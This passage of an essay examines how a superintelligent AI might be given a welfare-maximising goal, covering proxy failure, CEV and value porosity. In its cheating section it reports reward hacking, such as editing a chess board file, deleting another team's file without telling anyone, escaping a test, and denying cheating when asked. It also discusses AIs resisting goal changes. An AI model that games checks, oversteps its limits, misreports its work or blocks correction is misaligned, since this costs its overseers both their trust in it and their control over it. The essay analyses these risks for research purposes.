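The drawback is that the rule often doesn't choose between options. A *Summary* of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* calls a similar middle position permissivism, on which our preferences can have gaps and need be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. Such gaps are tolerable in a person, but an AI that may either take the gamble or refuse it still has to do one or the other. Its designers would need a further rule to decide which, or an accident of programming would determine what happens to the accessible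 region.

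## Giving an AI the goal

The value-loading problem is how to give a machine a goal so that it actually pursues it. This problem would remain even if philosophers agreed on what welfare is, how to measure it and how to add it up. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a conflict between safety and simplicity. Programmers could fairly easily write the goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible, but a superintelligence with that goal would probably not be safe, since calculating more digits takes more computers. A goal such as coherent extrapolated volition might turn out well, but nobody knows how to write it in code.

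Developers can't make up for an imperfect goal here by limiting what the AI can do, because the proposal depends on an AI powerful enough to settle billions of galaxies.

### Four methods and their signals

The most direct method is to write the goal as a formula or program, which the AI applies to its own model of the world. The formula has to identify the happy beings in that model, and any mistake in the definition becomes part of the goal. Oesterheld's formula for satisfied preferences shows how hard this is, since no computer could calculate it even for a simple grid of cells. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in 1984 that it is dangerous to give a servant a wish without understanding exactly how the servant will carry it out, and that the danger grows with the number of methods the servant can choose from.

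Developers don't build today's leading models this way. The models first learn to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the desired result, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA explains in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a program, the score might be the share of automatic tests that the new code passes.

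Training an AI to maximise that number may fail to make it pursue welfare in two ways. The scorer may measure the wrong thing, as when the tests miss a bug. Or the scorer may be right about everything that happens in training, but the AI may still learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour there. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) points out that even a perfect reward function would not determine what an AI learns, because this also depends on which situations the AI happens to explore during training.

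An AI can also learn values from people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists several kinds of evidence it could use, including people's choices between options, demonstrations of good behaviour, and corrections. With language models, people usually compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict how much people will approve of an answer, and the main model is trained to produce answers with high predicted approval.

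People can approve only of what they can see, and they often misjudge what will be good for them. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) notes that we are bad at predicting how much we will enjoy future situations. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* describes a hypothetical woman whose AI looks after her savings. When she retires, she finds she is rich only on paper and can't reliably pay for what she needs. Animals, infants and people who don't exist yet make no choices the AI could learn from, although they may make up nearly all of those whose welfare is at stake.

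Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also write down principles for their models. In one version of this method, an AI rates how well an answer fits the principles, and that rating becomes the reward. This helps because a principle can mention animals or future people, and a model trained on so much human writing can usually apply the word "well-being" as people ordinarily do. But the training doesn't cover situations such as rearranging a galaxy. A principle of promoting well-being also leaves open whether an endless loop of pleasure counts.

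### Taking the goal literally

Bostrom's term for achieving a stated goal in a way its authors would hate is perverse instantiation. Aliman and Kester collect examples from Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and add one of their own:

| Goal | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses our faces into permanent smiles |
| Make us happy | Puts electrodes in our pleasure centres |
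| Make all people happy | Kills everyone, so that nobody is unhappy |
| Make all people flourish | Secretly kills people until the few who are left, who know nothing about it, all flourish |

These go wrong for different reasons. A smile is only a sign of happiness, so the first AI may produce no welfare. The electrodes might produce real pleasure, and a hedonist could object only that hedonium would be more efficient. The killings satisfy the goal because of the word "all". If the goal were to maximise total welfare, the death of happy people would count as a loss, unless the AI could replace them with something happier.

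An AI could also alter the sensor it uses to measure how happy people are. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a similar real case. Palisade Research told AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked its environment in 88 per cent of runs and won by means such as editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

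Whether a superintelligence would do this with welfare depends on its final goal. If the goal is a high reading, altering the sensor is the easiest way to get one, but if the goal is the happiness that the sensor is supposed to detect, a false reading only makes the work harder. Muehlhauser and Helm likewise distinguish agents that pursue reward from agents that pursue a certain state of the world. They doubt that the first kind could become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Their doubt seems much too confident now that developers use reinforcement learning to train their best models.

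A better psychological account of well-being would rule out some of the examples. One scientific account has five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. People with frozen faces or electrodes in their brains would do badly on most of these. But Aliman and Kester point out that the secret killings would still satisfy the goal, because everyone left alive would score well on all five.

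Their own solution is to score the whole path from the present to the outcome by how people today react when they imagine it or experience it in virtual reality. Most people are horrified by a secret genocide, so the plan would get a low score. But this scoring also gives a powerful AI a reason to influence how people react, perhaps by designing the simulations to make its preferred plan look attractive. It also lets people alive now overrule beings who might see things differently.

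Muehlhauser and Helm argue that no moral theory anyone has yet proposed would give us a universe we want if a very powerful agent carried it out literally. Their genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce for ever. It has enough power to use methods nobody expects, and no common sense to fill in what the instructions leave out. Besides goals based on pleasure, they consider three others:

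- An AI that minimises human suffering painlessly kills everyone.
- An AI that satisfies human desires rewires people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. This is easier than building a utopia, because people's actual desires are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's.
- An AI that follows rules gets stuck when they conflict or don't cover a case. Even "never harm a human" gives no answer if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

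Philosophers have found unpleasant counterexamples to every moral theory so far, so the next theory will probably have some too. A superintelligence following that theory would make them real everywhere. This is a good reason to distrust any short formula. It is a weaker argument that all the theories are false, because it relies on our reactions to the outcomes, and defenders of hedonium already dismiss those reactions.

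The assumption that the machine has no common sense is also outdated. Aliman and Kester quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed that short summaries of human values get their usual meaning only within human culture. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of that culture, and one asked to make people happy is unlikely to suggest electrodes. But Yudkowsky's point about smiley faces still applies, because an AI can know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else.

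### How optimisation magnifies errors

A measure of welfare can be accurate on average and still mislead an AI that picks whatever scores highest, because some high scores come from errors. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans. Their true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the errors in measuring them. On average, the top-scoring plan will score about 46 points more than a typical plan, and about 23 of those points will be error. The AI has still chosen well, since the plan is about 23 points better than a typical one.

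Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the AI measures 999 plans in every 1,000 perfectly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining plan is worth nothing, but it makes the sensor show 1,000.

| Plans the AI compares | Chance that it picks one that fools the sensor | Average score of its choice | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 51 | 50 |
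| 10 | 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 185 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 669 | 37 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 1,000 | almost 0 |

Comparing more plans improves the outcome up to about a hundred plans, then makes it worse, even though the score keeps rising. Developers who tested the AI on a hundred plans would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* quotes a study that found a similar pattern in experiments with flawed reward functions, where more capable agents often scored higher on the stated goal but did worse on the real one.

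An AI can also cause a disaster by measuring some things perfectly and leaving others out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a simple model with four main assumptions:

1. People care about L features of the world, and their utility U rises continuously with each.
2. Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
3. The AI's goal, the proxy, rises continuously with each of J features and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L.
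4. The AI eventually raises the proxy as high as resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Suppose the proxy includes pleasure but not friendship, and some friendship remains. The AI could raise its score by removing a little more friendship and using the resources for pleasure, so the world hasn't reached its final state.

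The minimum might be tolerable, so this is not necessarily a disaster. The second theorem gives the condition under which it can be as bad as you like. Write C(s) ≤ 0 if there are enough resources for a state of the world s. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy and every u, however low, the AI drives utility down to u or below whenever one of the omitted features has a low enough minimum. It typically holds when each feature matters less, or costs more, the more of it there already is.

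Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. If no feature can fall below zero, the system might go through these stages:

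| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good work at first, then undoes it partway through. The damage is modest because no feature can fall below zero. Many parts of a good life also have a minimum of zero, such as the number of friends a person has. Suffering can get much worse before it reaches any limit, if there is one, so a goal that left it out could do far more harm.

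The theorem doesn't cover every possible goal. Suppose that utility is pleasure plus knowledge, and that a unit of resources always produces one unit of either. An AI that shifts all resources from knowledge to pleasure then loses no utility. A hedonist who is right about welfare and has measured pleasure correctly hasn't left anything out of the goal. But anyone who thinks that several things make a life good, and that the first friend matters more than the hundredth, has reason to worry about leaving something out.

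### Cheating by current models

The same problem appears in today's models as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, began publishing measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

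| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The huge range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even the best rate leaves some risk. If a model cheats on 0.8 per cent of tasks, independently each time, it has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

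Harder tests have produced more cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

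Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security challenges, each with three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The models also searched the web less and probed the test's systems more, so the instructions partly changed how they cheated. The experiment tested instructions given with the task, and training a model on written principles may have a stronger effect.

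These cases show that training on a score can produce an AI that pursues the score at the expense of the task, which is a reason for some caution about giving an AI a welfare goal. But nobody told these models to maximise welfare, and cheating in a test doesn't prove that a model has any lasting final goal. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that such a model will behave worse when more is at stake. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 that supports this worry, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

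A low cheating rate is also less reassuring for welfare than for software. Gray Swan's researchers can recognise cheating because they know what the agent was supposed to do. Someone checking an AI that had filled a galaxy with apparently happy minds would need to know whether they were really happy, and no one has a test for that.

### Whether one mistake loses most of the value

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that a future can seem wonderful and still miss most of what it could have achieved. For example, a civilisation of artists and scientists wastes resources that could have supported far more pleasure, if pleasure is all that matters, while a universe of blissful machines loses nearly all the value it could have had if knowledge and friendship matter too. A civilisation could also go wrong on the rights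 of digital minds, the number of people, the balance between happiness and suffering, or who gets which galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of such factors rather than a sum. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because one score is 0.03.

In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors the expected value is

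(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

A future better than 75 per cent of the possibilities is still worth only about 0.034, while one in the top 0.1 per cent is worth about 0.48. The result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If one cause, such as how carefully a civilisation thinks about ethics, gave all five the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17. That is about five times the expected value with independent factors, even though each factor still averages a half.

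Carl Shulman raised a problem for anyone who hopes to improve such a future. If dozens of factors have to go right, fixing one still leaves the others wrong. Going from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible value is a tenfold improvement, but it adds much less value than protecting a civilisation that would get everything right. MacAskill replied that this is a good objection if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

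A more basic objection is that a wide range of futures would achieve most of what matters. One example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, safe and wonderfully happy, on an Earth that is a natural paradise, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), that they share this intuition. Given a choice between this utopia for certain and a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise, they feel strongly drawn to the utopia.

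They reject the intuition because the moral views that would support it are hard to make plausible. The total view doesn't support it, since a hundred billion people use almost none of the accessible region. A view that does support it has to put a low ceiling on value, and that ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applied to the whole universe, humanity's contribution would be such a small part of the total that value would still rise almost in proportion to that contribution.

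Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. If it caps each separately and then subtracts the bad from the good, a future can lose half of its possible value when as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes into bad things. If it subtracts first and then caps the result, a tiny shift in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. A commenter proposed a version of Ng's variable-value rule in which the value of bad worlds doesn't level off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden shift, but thought it would probably make near-term extinction look better than taking a chance on the future.

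The numbers in the product model are only illustrations, and someone may reasonably trust the intuition about the common-sense utopia more than any of these theories. For that person, the argument is a reason not to give the universe to a maximiser, because a very good future is available without one. A supporter of the original proposal can't give the same reply, because if the goal is to produce as much welfare as possible, the common-sense utopia is a near-total failure and almost every galaxy has to go to one very specific use.

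### Near misses and vast suffering

A mistake in the goal could also make the future worse than an empty universe. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that an AI with almost the right goal could cause more suffering than one whose goal has nothing to do with human values. An AI maximising paperclips would have little reason to create minds, except as workers or in simulations, whereas one maximising welfare would fill galaxies with them. Those minds might all suffer if the AI is wrong about how they feel.

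The simplest such mistake is a wrong sign. An AI that tries to maximise a quantity V, representing everything humans value, is one small change away from maximising −V. With that change, it would use its detailed knowledge of what makes life good to make life as bad as possible.

An AI could also learn the wrong priorities from people. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought the risk of improper dreams mattered more than the pain. An AI that learned its values partly from human history might give too much weight to such attitudes, or to people's enjoyment of seeing others punished. And if developers taught the AI to care only about humans, it could use other minds whenever they were useful, even if they suffered.

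Even a goal that counts everyone's pleasure and pain correctly might allow enormous suffering along the way. Suppose an AI could start building space probes now with workers that suffer, or spend another day designing workers that don't. Sotala and Gloor cite a figure from Bostrom of 10¹⁴ potential lives lost for each second of delay, which comes to nearly 10¹⁹ a day. An AI that took this figure literally would use the suffering workers unless their misery outweighed the value of all those lives. It would be following its goal correctly, since adding up welfare permits any suffering that produces a larger gain.

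Sotala and Gloor don't estimate how likely any of this is. They do describe ways to reduce the danger. One is a fallback goal, a simpler aim that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. This goal might be just to buy time while people work on the problem. They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the fallback, because a rival AI could then create suffering as a threat.

Another safeguard, which comes from Yudkowsky, is never to give the AI a complete representation of human values. If the AI lacks the information needed to identify the worst outcomes, flipping the sign of its goal can't make it aim for them. But this safeguard is hard to combine with the proposal, because a welfare maximiser needs exact information about what makes life go well or badly.

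### Asking for less

Developers could guard against a flawed goal by limiting how far the AI maximises it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the simplest way is to have the AI leave every feature outside its goal unchanged. With a suitable proxy goal, any gain in the AI's score is then a real gain. But nobody can list all the features the AI has to leave alone. Other researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the world, measured against how it would have been if the AI had never existed. An AI with a strong penalty might be useful on Earth, but it would almost certainly not transform galaxies for any purpose.

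People could instead let the AI work for a while, look at the result and change its goal. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the AI might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before anyone could react, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI doesn't waste resources, people can be sure of some improvement by telling it to work on the features that would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four features reach 5, they are equally worth improving, so people stop the AI at a utility of 20.

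This works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. Both conditions are doubtful for a superintelligence, and most of the accessible region is too far away for people to hear of a problem and correct it.

Bostrom's *value porosity* is a much stranger alternative. It gives the AI a goal that other superintelligences, perhaps far beyond our reach, could satisfy using very few resources. For example, the goal might be for each of them to make a particular small data file (Bostrom calls it a cookie). The aim is acausal trade, a deal between agents who can't communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will too. Alien AIs make the cookie, and in return our AI uses some of its resources to serve their goals. If some of those goals include the welfare of civilisations that build AIs,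 serving them might include looking after us.

The cookie would be an addition to the main goal, as insurance in case that goal turned out wrong. When the main goal has a value U₁ of zero or more, the AI maximises

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

where U₂ is the share of alien AIs that have made the cookie and γ sets how much this matters. The tiny number ε gives the AI a reason to want cookies even when U₁ is zero. Suppose that the main goal has gone wrong and the AI wants only paperclips, that it controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and that γ is 0.1. If trade could raise U₂ from 0 to 0.01, the AI would multiply its utility by 1.001, so it would give up as much as 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, or about 100 million. Bostrom's paper gives a billion, which seems to be a slip.

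Suppose the aliens capture only 1 per cent of this gain, only 1 per cent of them care about humans, and those who do give us 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. We would still get about 100 galaxies, far more than today's people could need.

The idea is attractive because a data file is much easier to define than happiness. But the file has to be one that a superintelligence could guess and that a civilisation like ours wouldn't produce by accident. The scheme also assumes that alien superintelligences exist, that acausal trade works, and that the aliens who want to help us have more influence than any who want to harm us. Even if it succeeded, it would protect some humans but fall far short of the greatest possible welfare. Bostrom presents it as a second-best option, in case nobody works out in time how to make an AI do what humanity would want on reflection.

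## Leaving the definition of the goal to the AI

Developers who can't define well-being could give an AI a procedure for working out what to value, and have it pursue whatever the procedure finds. This is indirect specification, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. In Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment, a genie causes a disaster by carrying out any of the moral theories they considered. They recommend that machine ethics researchers look into theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

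Moral views also change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) notes that people still remember segregated buses, and asks which of today's normal practices will one day be viewed as slavery is now. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He argues that programming "Four Great Moral Principles" into an AI would lock in the morality of a few programmers and leave out most of what people care about.

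Bostrom's 2014 book compares three procedures:

- Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): do what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer.
- Moral rightness: do what is morally best, whatever that turns out to be.
- Moral permissibility: among the acts that morality permits, do the one that humanity's extrapolated volition favours.

CEV needs only facts about people. Moral rightness and moral permissibility also need moral facts for the AI to discover.

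### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is for B. CEV applies this idea to the whole of humanity and to much harder questions:

1. The AI starts with all humans alive today and models their minds in as much detail as it needs. The programmers' wishes count for no more than anyone else's.
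2. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means that it also has to model how they would influence one another.
3. It checks how far to trust each result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much someone's wishes conflict, as when a person would turn down a banana but complain about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
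4. It looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes are clear and predictable, without strong opposition.
5. It acts on the wishes that cohere, which may include a wish to replace the whole procedure with a better one.

A person's wish to be better can overturn their decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

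Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them.

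Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes come from factual disagreements, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up.

Where people still disagree, the AI is not supposed to take sides. If the answer depends on choices that humanity has yet to make, it leaves the options open. If people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere at all, it may try a few variations on the method, such as extrapolating further. If those fail too, it shuts down, because humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

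Within days of writing down the rules about agreement, Yudkowsky worried that they would make it too hard to replace a bad procedure with a good one, so he reduced them to guesses about what a pleasant future might include. CEV is therefore more a way of asking people what constitution they want than a finished constitution.

### The three procedures on one case

Here is an invented case in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true and people would rather survive. The AI can choose between three plans:

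- Hedonium: it converts all 100 billion galaxies, and everyone dies.
- Preserve: it converts every galaxy except the Milky Way, where people live on.
- Settlement: people and their descendants spread through all the galaxies, producing a tenth as much pleasure as Hedonium.

Even after idealisation, people prefer Settlement to Preserve and Preserve to Hedonium. The first row of the table gives the result, and each of the other rows gives the result with one assumption changed.

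| Assumptions | CEV | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the act that produces most pleasure is permissible | Settlement | Hedonium | Hedonium |
| Any act that achieves 99 per cent of the best result is permissible | Settlement | Hedonium | Preserve |
| On reflection, people want above all to do what is morally best | Hedonium | Hedonium | Hedonium |
| There are no moral facts | Settlement | Fallback plan | Fallback plan |

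In the first row, only the best act is permissible, so moral permissibility is as demanding as moral rightness, and people's wishes matter only as a tie-breaker. Moral permissibility protects us only if morality permits some acts that are less than the best. If morality simply forbids killing everyone, moral rightness protects us too.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, says that if there are moral facts, having the AI do what is morally right is better than having it follow our coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), though it may be terrible for us. Grace adds that if people care about objective morality, CEV would lead the AI to investigate it anyway. Aiming for moral rightness therefore makes a difference only if people would not follow morality even after reflecting on it. One commenter thought this could be a reason to choose moral rightness, since our true values might be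 so bad that CEV would involve unacceptable suffering.

### Objections and replies

Moral rightness and moral permissibility both rely on moral facts, which may not exist. Häggström is inclined to think that there is no objective morality, and suggests telling the AI to shut down, or do something harmless, if it discovers this. The fallback could also be CEV. But the AI has to be able to recognise a moral fact, or the lack of one. Another commenter on Grace's summary said that philosophers test moral theories by asking whether they have repugnant implications, and worried that an AI without our evolutionary history might have no sense of what is repugnant. Designers might have to supply some human intuitions to get it started, which would make moral rightness much more like CEV.

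CEV has a similar problem, because the result depends on how people are idealised. The AI could teach people facts in a different order, or let them change themselves before or after they learn more, and end up with different people. Grace doubts that behind every vague request there is a specific thing the person really means. A commenter went further, arguing that if the test is what you would agree to in some hypothetical situation, and the situations include torture or direct changes to your brain, the AI can adopt any goal.

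Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different stable results, and doesn't mind as long as each is a nice place to live. He would let programmers try about three versions if the early ones fail, but no more, since someone who looks through sixteen for one they like is rigging the outcome. Accepting any of these results is reasonable if they are all about equally good. But if only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, two pleasant results could differ enormously in value, and which one we got would depend on the programmers' choice of procedure.

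Even a perfect extrapolation might horrify everyone alive. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an American from 1800 the America of 2000. Many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and we shouldn't want them to have had a veto. So if people today hated the result, we couldn't tell from their reaction whether the procedure had failed or succeeded. He considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge could prevent a disaster but couldn't adjust the details, because adjusting them would amount to taking over the world.

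The worst case is that most people turn out to be nasty even after idealisation. If 80 per cent of humanity didn't care about fairness, they might vote for a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to rule it out in advance, because a programmer who wrote in a bill of rights would be imposing one person's morality on everybody. He expects the procedure's successor to include a bill of rights, but this is a guess, and so a weak safeguard for anyone who worries about suffering on a cosmic scale.

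The extrapolation could also cause harm before it produces an answer. If predicting people accurately takes detailed simulations, these might be conscious. Yudkowsky would forbid conscious simulations, but concedes that this could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious.

Yudkowsky tries to prevent permanent mistakes by allowing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to rewrite its own rules. If people would later regret the rules, the rules change now. For the same reason, he begins with a collective decision instead of granting each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. A collective decision can still give each person a separate domain, but if people start with separate domains, nobody can revise how the domains work. For example, a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into some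 kind of super-infant.

However, the procedure for finding mistakes may itself be mistaken. If the AI has a wrong model of what people would regret, it will find no reason to change. The programmers can still switch it off before they set it irrevocably in motion, but Yudkowsky thinks they must eventually give up that power.

### Whether a superintelligence would become ethical anyway

Perhaps nobody has to design such a procedure, because a superintelligence would arrive at something similar by itself. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for this mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts:

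1. Programmers can't write down a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the AI has turned all the people and paper into paperclips.
2. The AI must therefore learn what its final goal is. Learning needs a standard of success, and any such standard seems to be the real final goal. Petersen's way out is coherence. An agent can adjust its beliefs and aims until they fit together, and this standard is too formal to count as a goal itself.
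3. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Hortense never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday, so she books surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will try to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She is practically at war with herself.
4. Software can copy and split itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
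5. The same link runs backwards. The AI is carrying on its designers' goals, and they are carrying on other people's. To work out its own goal, it has to make sense of everyone's.

Petersen thinks that looking for coherence among all creatures' goals is ethical reasoning, or very close to it. The paperclip maximiser would realise why people want paperclips and make a sensible number of useful ones. By the same reasoning, a welfare maximiser would consider why people wanted more well-being, and probably not kill them to produce it.

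Petersen admits that coherence alone is not enough, since a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. The argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to program directly, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly specified piece of metal. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because several plausible claims must all be true. Five independent claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, would give about 33 per cent.

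Even that seems generous, because the fifth step, Petersen's own addition, moves from understanding why others want something to wanting it too. Children often understand exactly what their parents hoped for but want something else. And if the lines between agents are blurred, it doesn't follow that the AI should give every agent's goals equal weight.

### Whether reflection leads people to the same moral view

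CEV depends on people's idealised wishes agreeing, and moral rightness depends on someone being willing to install it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under good conditions, come to accept the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If they would, even a world dictator might well create a nearly ideal future, and a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely, but they consider five reasons for optimism.

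People's current agreement about values is weak evidence that they would agree after more reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can provide pure bliss or pure preference satisfaction, people who value one will want a very different world from people who value the other. Some agreement is also just conformity. The Mormon Church's president had a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. And people have done very little moral reflection so far. Their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after each has walked ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

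Moral views would seem to have improved however they had changed, because we judge the past by modern values. Liberal values may have spread because particular countries won wars, or because they suit industrial economies, and neither cause is certain to continue when human labour has no economic value. Past progress also depended on oppressed groups speaking up for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can't do that, and designers could create digital servants that never complain. By some standards, there has also been regress. A total utilitarian might regret that American women stopped having four children each, since the United States could otherwise have had more than a billion people by now.

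With help from superintelligent advisers, each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of years. This would clear up factual mistakes and bad logic, but people who start from different values could still reach different conclusions. They might also ignore the advice. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that after aeons of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Most people in that position probably still wouldn't give the money away.

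*Rich people can afford to be altruistic.* Most selfish desires are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones. Suppose someone gets ln(*s*) units of satisfaction from spending *s* million pounds on themselves, and 0.01 units from each million they give away. They will keep £100 million and give away the rest, which is half of a £200 million fortune but 99.9 per cent of a £100 billion one. But some selfish desires have no such limit. People could want ever more copies of themselves, or ever more galaxies. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion. If that earns $800 billion a year, the $50 billion or so they give away is around 6 per cent of their income.

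People who care about distant generations save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow, and with it their influence over the future. But a patient person can also be selfish or badly mistaken, and the main decisions may come too soon for saving to make much difference.

The main argument against convergence starts from the claim that, if there are moral facts, the truth will probably strike most people as very strange. If moral beliefs motivate people by their nature, many will avoid learning the truth, and if they don't, people can learn it and carry on as before.

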